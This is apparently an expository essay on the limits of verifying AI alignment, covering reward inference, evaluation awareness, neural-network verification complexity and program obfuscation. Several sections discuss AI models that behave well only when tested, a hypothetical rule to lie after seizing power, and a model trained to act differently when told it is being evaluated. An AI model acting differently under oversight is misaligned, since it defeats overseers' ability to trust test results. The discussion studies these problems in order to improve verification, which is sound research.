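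Assumptions about the planner can make it possible to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. If the observer assumes that the person is perfectly rational, watching their choices in enough different environments can determine the reward function, except for changes that do not affect the choices, such as doubling every reward. A weaker assumption, noisy rationality, is that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. It can mislead because people also make systematic mistakes. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer the strength of the bias and the reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because observation alone cannot establish them. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is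 acting irrationally.

The same mathematics applies to an AI system's behaviour. If we assume that a program is rational and fix a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit its behaviour equally well, its behaviour determines its reward function. Having a particular reward function is then a behavioural property, which brings it within the scope of Rice's theorem.

### Behaviour seen only in tests

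An observer who knows the whole policy is in a much better position than a tester, who sees only part of it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what tests can show about a model that may be able to tell when someone is testing it. His preprint describes a model's alignment by a hypothesis about how it would behave in every possible interaction. His theorem has three assumptions:

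- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include some under which the model's behaviour depends on cues that distinguish testing from use.
- At least two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions and disagree on others.

No test of this kind can distinguish those two hypotheses, because they agree on every test by the third assumption. The proof does not need the second assumption, which only helps explain why such pairs exist. The theorem therefore restates a familiar limit on finite testing. Because of the cues, though, even adding more tests of the same recognisable kind may not help.

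Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. In the tests, guardrails always flank the bridge. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees too few of them. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48.4 per cent. The testers could have exposed the second agent by removing the guardrails from some tests, but only if they had thought of guardrails as a possible cue.

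Some people reply that training favours simple behaviour and so would not produce an extra rule for behaving differently during testing. Santos-Grueiro responded by training a language model to answer differently when told it is being evaluated. This shows that deliberate training can produce such behaviour, but not that ordinary training does.

A better reply is that verifying safety requires only ruling out the dangerous hypotheses, not narrowing the rest to one. By Santos-Grueiro's definition, alignment is verifiable only if no other hypothesis would produce the same test results. Two models that differ only in how they spell a rare word on an untested input would both count as unverifiable, although neither is dangerous. Finite testing alone cannot rule out the dangerous hypotheses, but it can when combined with an assumption about how models behave between tests. Santos-Grueiro allows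 for this, since he claims neither that testing is useless nor that good test results imply deception.

He also proves a result that favours testing. A model's behaviour can differ between testing and use only to the extent that the available cues reveal which situation it is in. If V is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information the cues carry about the situation, then V ≤ √(2I). If the two situations are equally likely and the cues let a model guess correctly 55 per cent of the time whether it is being tested, I is about 0.005 in natural units, and no action can be more than about 10 percentage points more likely in use than in testing. That is far too large a difference for a catastrophic action, so testers would need to make the situations much harder to tell apart.

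### Rules with an expiry date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further and calls AI alignment "a fool's errand". In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to do so until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit every observation anyone could have made before that date. Since infinitely many such rules fit any set of observations, he concludes that researchers can never know which one a model has learned until it misbehaves. He claims that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do, cannot solve this problem either.

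That midnight has passed and no AI took power, so a system following the second rule would now behave honestly indefinitely, because it would defect only on an input that never occurs. The argument applies again if the rule uses a later date.

Arvan's argument is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to describe things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The puzzle applies to all of science, so an obvious objection is that if Arvan's argument held, we could not trust gravity either. The forum post *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* answers that simplicity may be a safe guide to nature, but that we cannot safely assume it is one for language models.

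Goodman's puzzle also makes it unclear what counts as simple, because a person who grew up using "grue" would need to mention a date to define "green". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, proposes defining the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what we can measure directly. The vocabulary is less open to choice for a network than for emeralds, because a network's weights and operations are fixed. A network can act on a date only if it computes something about the date from its input. But a language model may already do this for other reasons, so the extra rule might add very little complexity.

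The number of functions that fit the training data does not determine how likely a model is to learn any one of them. In the experiment with remainders after division by 113, the network never saw about 8,900 of the possible pairs, each of which had 113 possible answers. So around 113⁸⁹⁰⁰ functions fitted its training data perfectly, yet it learned almost exactly the intended one. Training favours some functions over others, so which rule a model learns is an empirical question. The experiment does not show that language models learn the intended rules for honesty.

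Testers can also set the date a model reads, so a rule that depends only on the date is easy to test. Arvan's example is harder to test because it also depends on the model having real power over humanity. No one can safely give a model that power to test it, and the model might recognise a simulation. This difficulty is the strongest part of Arvan's argument, and it matches Santos-Grueiro's point about cues.

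Arvan proposes controlling AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. This works only if AI systems keep responding to those incentives. By his own reasoning, a system that has responded so far might be following a rule that will make it stop responding later.

### What access to the internals settles

A model's weights and the arithmetic that uses them fix its output for every input, so they determine which function it computes. Test results leave this open. The proof for the network that computes the larger of two numbers ruled out every alternative function from the weights, including any with an expiry date. A model that reads a bounded amount of text has finitely many possible prompts, not the "uncountably large" number Arvan describes. Testing them all would be intractable, but the weights still determine the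 function.

His objection is stronger against interpretability research that labels a network's parts by watching when they become active. A part that responds to lies in every experiment may respond to something else in a new situation. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for making interpretability a central aim of AI development, but concedes that the methods are hard to scale and that a network's representations may not match human concepts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of such research have failed to give insight into AI behaviour. It notes that Google DeepMind researchers decided to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, their main tool for breaking a network's activity into meaningful parts. These criticisms apply to the methods available in 2025 and do not show that the weights lack the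 information.

Knowing the whole computation can also distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the two cards. Reading her algorithm would show whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half.

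This works only if the quantities in the algorithm mean what their names suggest, and the quantities in a trained network have no names. In a comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes raised the same difficulty about people, suggesting that even a perfect model of a brain would not reveal its owner's preferences without a function that takes a snapshot of the model and outputs the beliefs, preferences and biases. Santos-Grueiro argues that two hypotheses with identical behaviour become distinguishable if they involve different internal activity, but he does not claim that current tools can provide robust guarantees.

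A definition could supply the missing function. For example, we could say that a quantity inside a system represents its goal if the system computes the quantity for each option, takes the option with the highest value, and would choose differently if someone altered the values. Researchers could test this by changing the quantity and seeing whether the choice changes. For the program that stores reversed scores and takes the lowest, raising an action's stored number makes the program less likely to choose it, so the negative of that number represents the goal.

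This fixes the sign of the reward only because the definition assumes that a system wants whatever it selects, so no system can be anti-rational. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and access to the weights does not remove the need for one. A large network may also contain many such quantities, or none that researchers can isolate, and a lookup table contains none. Even if a verifier proved that a network had no harmful goal in this sense, it would still need to check separately that the network never opens the safe.

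## Finite networks: decidable in principle, costly in practice

The undecidability results do not apply to an ordinary network on an ordinary computer. Its values have a fixed number of bits, its inputs have a maximum size, and it always halts, so a verifier could run it on every input and check each output, as in the scheme of Melo and colleagues.

Trying every input is infeasible for a language model. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens and a prompt of 1,000 positions, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A computer a trillion times faster would reduce the exponent in the running time by only 12. Verification in practice therefore requires a far faster method, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no such method works for every network.

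### A logic problem inside a network

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. It is NP-complete if, in addition, there is an efficient way to translate every other problem in NP into it. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all. A standard example is 3SAT, which starts from a logical formula such as

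(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)

and asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes the whole formula true. Each bracket, called a clause, contains three terms. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but with 100 letters there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices.

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Like Bournez and colleagues, they ask whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output, such as opening the safe.

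The proof builds a network that evaluates a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not a" is 1 − a. For each clause, the network adds the three terms to get a sum s and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The result is 1 if at least one term is true, because s is then at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds the clause results. In the example, the total is 2 exactly when the formula is true.

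Fractional inputs are still a problem. If every letter is set to ½, each clause has s = 1.5 and counts as true, so every formula would appear to have a solution. To prevent this, the network also computes ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) for each input x. For x between 0 and 1, this equals 0.1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution if and only if some input gives a total of 2 and keeps all these extra outputs at 0.1. A verifier that could efficiently determine whether any given network has such an input would solve 3SAT efficiently, and with it every problem in NP. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2017 proof did not fully exclude fractional solutions that correspond to no choice of true and false.

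Sälzer and Lange also had to show that the problem belongs to NP, which requires short evidence that a bad input exists. They used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, because the input itself could contain real numbers with endlessly many digits. Once the list is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can efficiently find a bad input that fits the list or show that none exists. So if any bad input exists, a short one does. This also means the problem can be solved efficiently if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

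Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative number, zero and one positive number). These are worst-case results, so they do not show that most such networks are hard to verify. If a network breaks its rule, there is always a short input that proves it, but nobody knows of a comparably short form of evidence that exists for every network that obeys its rule.

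### Approximate answers

A developer might accept an estimate of the network's highest output to within some margin, but a variation on the same construction shows that finding one can be just as hard. For a formula with c clauses, the new network's output is the clause total minus a penalty of 3c times each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. The clauses contain 3c terms, so moving an input by some distance changes the clause total by at most 3c times that distance. Rounding an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore never lowers the output, so the output reaches its maximum with every input at 0 or 1. At such points the output equals the number of true clauses, so the maximum is c if the formula has a solution and at most c − 1 if it has none.

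Subtracting c − 1, applying a ReLU and multiplying by 1,000 makes the network's highest output 1,000 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it has none. An efficient algorithm that always estimated the highest output to within 499 would therefore solve 3SAT. So unless P = NP, every fast and sound method, including interval bounds, must be extremely loose on some networks.

### Transformers, recurrent networks and outside memory

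Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers a simplified kind in which each position draws on just one other, and examines the problem of determining whether two such transformers give the same verdict on every text of any length. This problem is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Theorists have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, which they only believe to be true of NP-complete problems. The paper's proof of EXPSPACE-completeness relies on transformers that encode very large counters, so the paper suggests looking for types of transformer that cannot encode such counters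 and may be easier to verify.

The same paper reports that Sälzer and colleagues proved verification undecidable for transformers with softmax attention, the usual kind, if their precision is finite but unbounded, meaning that each calculation uses finitely many digits but there is no limit on how many. Deployed models fix the number of digits in advance, so the result does not cover them.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. State space models, which some developers use in place of transformers, work in a similar way. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, ask whether any input sequence makes such a model accept. The problem is undecidable in general, and either of two restrictions makes it decidable:

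- With a maximum sequence length, it is NP-complete if the size of the problem counts every position in the sequence. If the maximum is written compactly as a binary number, a short description can allow a very long sequence, and the problem becomes harder relative to the length of the description.
- With a fixed number of bits for each stored value, it is decidable even for sequences of unlimited length. Depending on how one writes the number of bits, it is either PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) or solvable with exponential memory.

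A fixed-precision model can receive infinitely many input sequences, so a verifier cannot try them all. But the model can be in only finitely many states, so the verifier can work out which states lead to which others and check whether an accepting state is reachable. If a state holds ten eight-bit numbers, there are 2⁸⁰ possible states, or about 10²⁴. The method fails for the undecidable networks of Bournez and colleagues, whose exact arithmetic allows infinitely many states.

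An AI agent can regain unlimited memory without unlimited precision by keeping notes in files. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an endless tape. A small network can carry out the rules, and a file that it can read and extend forever can serve as the tape. Together they can perform any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them. This requires both unlimited storage and unlimited steps, since an agent with a step limit can touch only a limited part of its files. An agent with m bits of storage in total, counting its own state, and no new input has at most 2^m configurations. After 2^m steps it has repeated one and will cycle forever, so it will never do anything it has not done by then. Its behaviour is therefore decidable, but for eight gigabytes of storage the number 2^m has about 19 billion digits.

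### Programs with a time limit

Pérez-Acle studies how much a time limit helps a gatekeeper who must approve or reject programs. If the rule is "do not open the safe within the first T steps", the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for T steps. The same is true of rules about confidentiality and about answering a given number of requests, if they apply only to the first T steps. With a time limit, all the rules Pérez-Acle considers are decidable.

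He then asks whether a checker could reach the verdict faster by reading the code. For any checker that always answers, he constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and the limit T. The program opens the safe if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker rejects it, so any verdict that leaves the program time to act is wrong. The checker can be right only if it takes so long that the program runs out of time before it can act. In that case the program has obeyed the rule, and approval is correct.

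An always-correct checker must therefore use nearly the whole step limit T on some program, up to a constant factor for the overhead of one program simulating another. That program is short because it needs only a copy of the checker and the number T. Raising T from a thousand to a billion adds about 20 binary digits. Pérez-Acle ran simulations of each checker on the program built against it, and only the checker that used the whole limit was right at every limit he tried.

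For programs with m bits of memory, the theorem implies that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. Pérez-Acle also proves that such a checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. In the worst case, an always-correct checker cannot be much faster than running the program for the full time in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a monitor blocks forbidden actions. A much faster checker must sometimes abstain or make mistakes.

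The theorem applies to programs that can run a copy of their checker. A feed-forward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it cannot run a checker that needs more. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents that write and run code. It also concerns a program's run on only one or a few inputs. Running a network once takes little compute, but verifying it can take a lot because there are so many possible inputs.

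### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's neurons that is responsible for some behaviour. A small circuit would be easier to understand and perhaps to verify. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse how hard it is to find a circuit in a multi-layer perceptron, a network of plain layers like those described earlier. Every standard transformer also contains multi-layer perceptrons.

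One of their problems asks for a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. This is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for shallow networks. Some other versions are harder still, as one would expect when the circuit must match the network on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit may then require a search. For many of these problems, they also rule out efficient methods that come close to the best answer or are right with high probability.

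Weaker requirements can be easy to meet. Adolfi and colleagues define a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, but may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. Finding one is feasible for a single input. If the neurons are removed one at a time in any fixed order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the whole network reproduces it and the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a removal in about 20 runs for a million neurons.

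A different order of removal may produce a different circuit, which is one way sensible methods can disagree. Adolfi and colleagues note that existing methods often give conflicting results, and many find circuits that match the network on the tested inputs but not on others. They attribute these failures partly to the difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

These results limit interpretability methods meant to find the smallest explanation of a behaviour. They matter less for verification, which can use any circuit that makes the proof easier, even if it isn't the smallest. But the verifier must then prove that the circuit's output differs from the network's by no more than a permitted amount on every relevant input. For ReLU networks, this is another reachability problem.

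### Why hard problems often have fast solutions

Engineers use SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logical formulas, to check computer chips and software, even though the problem is NP-complete. A solver avoids trying every combination by setting one letter, working out what this forces, and continuing until it finds a solution or a contradiction. In the example formula, if a and b are true, the second clause forces c to be true. When a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it finds a small set of choices responsible and never tries that combination again. If the contradiction involves three letters out of 100, this eliminates an eighth of all the combinations.

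How well this works depends on the formula. Formulas that describe chips often have a few variables that determine most of the others, and the solver can exploit this. Some families of formulas still take exponentially long, as NP-completeness leads us to expect, and solvers give up on these after a time limit.

Network verifiers use the same approach, with ReLUs in place of letters. A verifier calculates bounds on the output, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it picks a ReLU and handles the on and off cases separately. If the bounds for one case prove the property, the verifier can skip every activation pattern in that case. Many ReLUs need no splitting because they stay on, or stay off, for every input in the region.

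VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, tests this directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 letters, which its designer converted into ReLU networks much like the one above. Half of the formulas have solutions. Trying 2¹⁰⁰ combinations at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, but four tools solved all 100 problems within a limit of around 100 seconds each. Formulas of this size are easy for a dedicated SAT solver, so the test shows that the worst-case bound is a poor guide to these cases, not that the tools can handle hard formulas.

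### What verifiers can now prove

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of very small networks, and without it the rate is 91 per cent. The results vary widely between benchmarks:

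| Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice meets set rules over ranges of flight conditions | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence's paraphrases get the right class | 1,080 | 100% |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to pixels do not change the class | 18 | 100% |
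| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 200 | 61.5% |

The aircraft networks show how much the tools have improved. In the original work, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The competition also includes control systems for which a property must hold throughout a bounded range of states, not just near one example. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of these, but the systems have only two to six input dimensions.

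The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved all 18 problems on a classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the problems on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the large classifier's problems change only a single pixel, and a small change tends to leave most ReLUs in the same mode. The ReluSplitter benchmark also illustrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute exactly the same function but have more ReLUs that can switch. A basic tool that calculates bounds without splitting cases solved 43 per cent of that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN solved all of it.

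The percentages do not estimate how often verification would succeed on a random image, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already solve. Each proof still covers a very large set of images. In the transformer benchmark, each of an image's 3,072 colour values may stay the same or move one step up or down on a 256-level scale. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, and the tool either covered all of them within 100 seconds or stopped without a proof.

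*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* describes transformers as largely beyond the reach of practical verification. The ones in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 transformer properties, but the designers had also removed most problems with counterexamples, so this benchmark can't reliably reveal a tool that approves false properties.

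Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT gave 94. The tools do not have to supply a proof that an independent program can check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. They also note that many methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. A proof may therefore not hold for the network as it runs on a computer when an output lies very close to the limit.

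Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but there is a trade-off. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained in this way that labels 83.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent of the images keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. It ran out of time on 6.6 per cent. A wider version labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3 per cent and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent.

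## Program obfuscation and what reading the code can reveal

The hardness results for verifying networks hold even when the verifier has every weight, but they do not show how much the weights help. A verifier with unlimited time could learn a program's behaviour on every bounded input by running it, so reading the code can reveal more about that behaviour only when time is limited. Cryptographers have studied this case closely because they want to publish programs that nobody can learn from by reading.

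An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) gives the example of Alice, who discovers a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses her method to break a cipher, without giving him the method itself. Programmers can scramble code by hand, but this doesn't guarantee that Alice's method will stay hidden. Barak and colleagues asked whether any obfuscator could guarantee it.

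### The virtual black box

Most of the theory concerns Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn a fixed number of input bits into output bits. They are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. A feed-forward network with fixed-precision arithmetic can be rewritten as a Boolean circuit.

Let O(C) be the result of applying an obfuscator O to a circuit C. Barak and colleagues call O a virtual black-box obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

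- O(C) computes the same function as C.
- O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
- For every efficient algorithm A that reads O(C) and answers yes or no, some efficient algorithm S that can only query C, and knows its size, answers yes with almost the same probability.

In symbols, the third condition is |Pr[A(O(C)) = yes] − Pr[S^C = yes]| ≤ ε, where S^C means that S may query C, and ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/|C| as the circuit grows.

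This condition is deliberately weak and protects only against readers who want a single yes-or-no answer. A stronger condition would require S to produce anything that A can produce. No obfuscator could meet it in general, because A can output O(C), a working copy of the program, and queries alone are often not enough to build one. Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can meet even the weak condition for all programs.

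### Running one program on another

The proof uses two programs built around two secret random 128-bit strings, α and β. The first, C, returns β if its input is α, and otherwise returns a string of zeros. The second, D, takes another program as input, runs it on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Eve has obfuscated versions of both programs. Without understanding either, she can give the code of the first to the second as input. Obfuscation preserves behaviour, so the first still turns α into β, and the second returns 1. If C is replaced with a program Z that always returns zeros, the second program returns 0 unless β is all zeros. So Eve can tell whether she has C or Z, however well the code is obfuscated.

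Someone who can only query the programs cannot do this. C differs from Z only on input α, and each guess at α has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. D returns 0 unless its input is a program that turns α into β, and such a program is just as hard to guess. After a trillion queries, the chance of having seen a nonzero output is about 10⁻²⁶ or less. They also cannot run D on C, because D takes C's code as input and they don't have it. Eve therefore learns one bit that no efficient querier can learn, which breaks the third condition.

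An obfuscated program is still a short description of a function, and other programs can take that description as input. Query access alone provides no such description.

To get the same result for a single program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D, with an extra input bit that selects which one to run. Eve splits the combined program and runs one half on the other. This may fail for Boolean circuits, because D accepts only inputs of a fixed length and the obfuscated C may be longer. They solve this with a version of D that doesn't need a program as input. It gives out the bits of α in encrypted form, performs single logical operations on encrypted bits, and reveals α to anyone who submits encrypted bits that decrypt to β. Eve can follow the gates of C one at a time, having D carry out each operation on encrypted bits, until she has an encrypted β that she can submit to receive α. Someone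 without C's code can't do this because they have no gates to follow.

The encryption requires one-way functions. An efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would itself provide one, so the proof that no such obfuscator exists needs no unproven assumptions.

Barak and colleagues also construct a family of circuits that nobody can obfuscate. An efficient algorithm can reconstruct the original code of any member of the family from any circuit that computes the same function. No efficient algorithm can predict one particular bit of that code if it can only query the function. The impossibility of obfuscation holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, or if the circuit it produces has a small chance of being wrong on each input.

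If factoring is hard, such circuits need only a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, each of which returns 1 when at least t of its inputs are 1. Two ReLUs can compute one such gate. If s of the inputs are 1, then ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) equals 1 when s is at least t, and 0 otherwise. So there are ReLU networks of fixed depth containing a secret that no efficient algorithm can find by querying them, but that can be recovered from any weights that produce the same outputs on the same bits. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and the secret has nothing to do with safety. But the counterexample proves that white-box access is sometimes far more powerful than black-box access.

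### Does code help in general?

Barak and colleagues also looked for a version of Rice's theorem for circuits. The theorem does not carry over directly, because efficient algorithms can decide some non-trivial behavioural properties of circuits. For example, a single query decides whether a circuit returns 0 when every input bit is 0, so reading the code gives no advantage for this property. They therefore conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a behavioural property of every circuit by reading it, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it by queries, given a bound on the circuit's size. They called this the "scaled-down Rice's theorem", and later researchers call it the black-box hypothesis. The algorithms in the conjecture may use randomness and make occasional errors.

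A proof of the hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP. Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a circuit return 1, is NP-complete. With queries alone, solving it for a circuit with n input bits takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries, because a circuit that always returns 0 can't be distinguished from one that returns 1 on a single input until that input is queried. If the hypothesis is true, reading the code cannot reduce this to polynomial time, so Circuit-SAT has no efficient algorithm.

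Assuming that one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the algorithm has to be right only on circuits from some specified set. Their unobfuscatable circuits are such a set. An algorithm that reads any circuit equivalent to a member can reconstruct the member and find the secret bit, but no efficient algorithm can do so by queries alone. This doesn't refute the original hypothesis, which concerns properties that an algorithm can decide for every circuit. Given an arbitrary circuit, the algorithm would also have to determine whether it behaves exactly like some member of the set, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

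*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) conjectures that the original hypothesis is false if and only if Circuit-SAT is easy to solve. The paper proves part of this. Suppose an efficient algorithm could read a circuit and tell whether it accepts (returns 1 on) an odd number of inputs. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani's efficient random procedure turns a circuit into a short list of others. If the original accepts nothing, neither does any circuit on the list. If it accepts something, at least half the time some circuit on the list accepts exactly one input. Since one is odd and zero is even, running the algorithm on each circuit in the list would solve Circuit-SAT.

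The same idea works for any non-trivial property that depends only on how many inputs a circuit accepts. For example, if the property is "accepts fewer than 1,000 inputs", we start with a circuit that accepts exactly 999 known inputs and flip its answer wherever the converted circuit accepts. If the converted circuit accepts one input outside the 999, the total becomes 1,000 and the property no longer holds.

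A safety example is a circuit that accepts an input whenever a given network responds to it unsafely. "There are no unsafe inputs" and "there are fewer than a thousand unsafe inputs" are then both properties of this kind. By the theorem, no efficient algorithm can decide either one for every circuit, even given the full code, unless a family of polynomial-size circuits solves Circuit-SAT. Random sampling does not contradict this because it only gives an estimate.

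Impagliazzo and colleagues settle the question for simpler kinds of program. A read-once branching program is a flow chart that tests each input bit at most once on any route. Someone with the chart can quickly check whether any route leads to "accept", whereas someone limited to queries may need exponentially many. This proves the hypothesis false for these programs without any unproven assumption. The hypothesis is true for monotone read-once formulas, which use only AND and OR and mention each input bit once. About n² queries are enough to reconstruct such a formula completely, so reading it gives no advantage.

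Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, described the original hypothesis as "still a major open problem", but proved versions for weak readers. One kind of reader consists of a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and must be exponentially large to determine whether a string y contains an odd number of ones. The string y can be written into the code of a circuit that behaves like C₁ if y has an odd number of ones and like C₂ otherwise. If C₁ has some behavioural property and C₂ lacks it, a reader that decides this property from the code also determines whether y has an odd number of ones. Readers of this kind that are not exponentially large therefore cannot decide any non-trivial behavioural property of general circuits, not even what a circuit returns on a given input. Neither can polynomial-size readers with two layers that also include majority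 gates. Practical verifiers perform much longer computations than these readers, so the theorem does not limit them.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

After ruling out the virtual black box, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not exclude. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, is an efficient randomised procedure that preserves what a circuit computes and meets one further condition. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, then their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) states the condition as follows, where R is any efficient algorithm:

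|Pr[R(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[R(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε

The networks x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) both return the larger of two numbers. Anyone can tell them apart from the plain code. But if the inputs are whole numbers with a fixed number of bits, and both networks are written as circuits of the same size, no efficient algorithm can tell which network a circuit obfuscated with iO came from. The same applies to the program that stores rewards and picks the highest and the equivalent program that stores costs and picks the lowest. So iO can hide structural properties, which on some definitions include a program's goal.

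Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is only guaranteed to hide differences between equivalent programs of the same size. A lookup table with 10³⁰ rows may behave exactly like a compact agent, but iO does not hide the difference between them unless someone first pads the agent to the table's size.

iO also does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every circuit for a function reveals a secret, as with the unobfuscatable family, then the obfuscated circuit reveals it too. Nor does the condition directly protect behavioural properties, because circuits that compute the same function share them.

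*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that iO is easy to achieve if the obfuscator doesn't have to be efficient. The obfuscator can list all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and output the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size are then turned into the same circuit, so their obfuscated versions can't be told apart. This search takes far too long to carry out, so the difficulty is to get a similar effect quickly.

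Two programs that accept inputs of any length are equivalent only if they agree on infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can decide this in general. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, construct a form of iO for these programs that guarantees indistinguishability only for pairs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular formal theory.

### The best any obfuscator can do

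Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proposed a definition that clarifies what iO achieves. They call an obfuscator "best-possible" if an efficient algorithm can learn nothing from the obfuscated program that it couldn't also learn from any other program of the same size with the same behaviour. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts their result that, for efficient obfuscators, this property is equivalent to iO.

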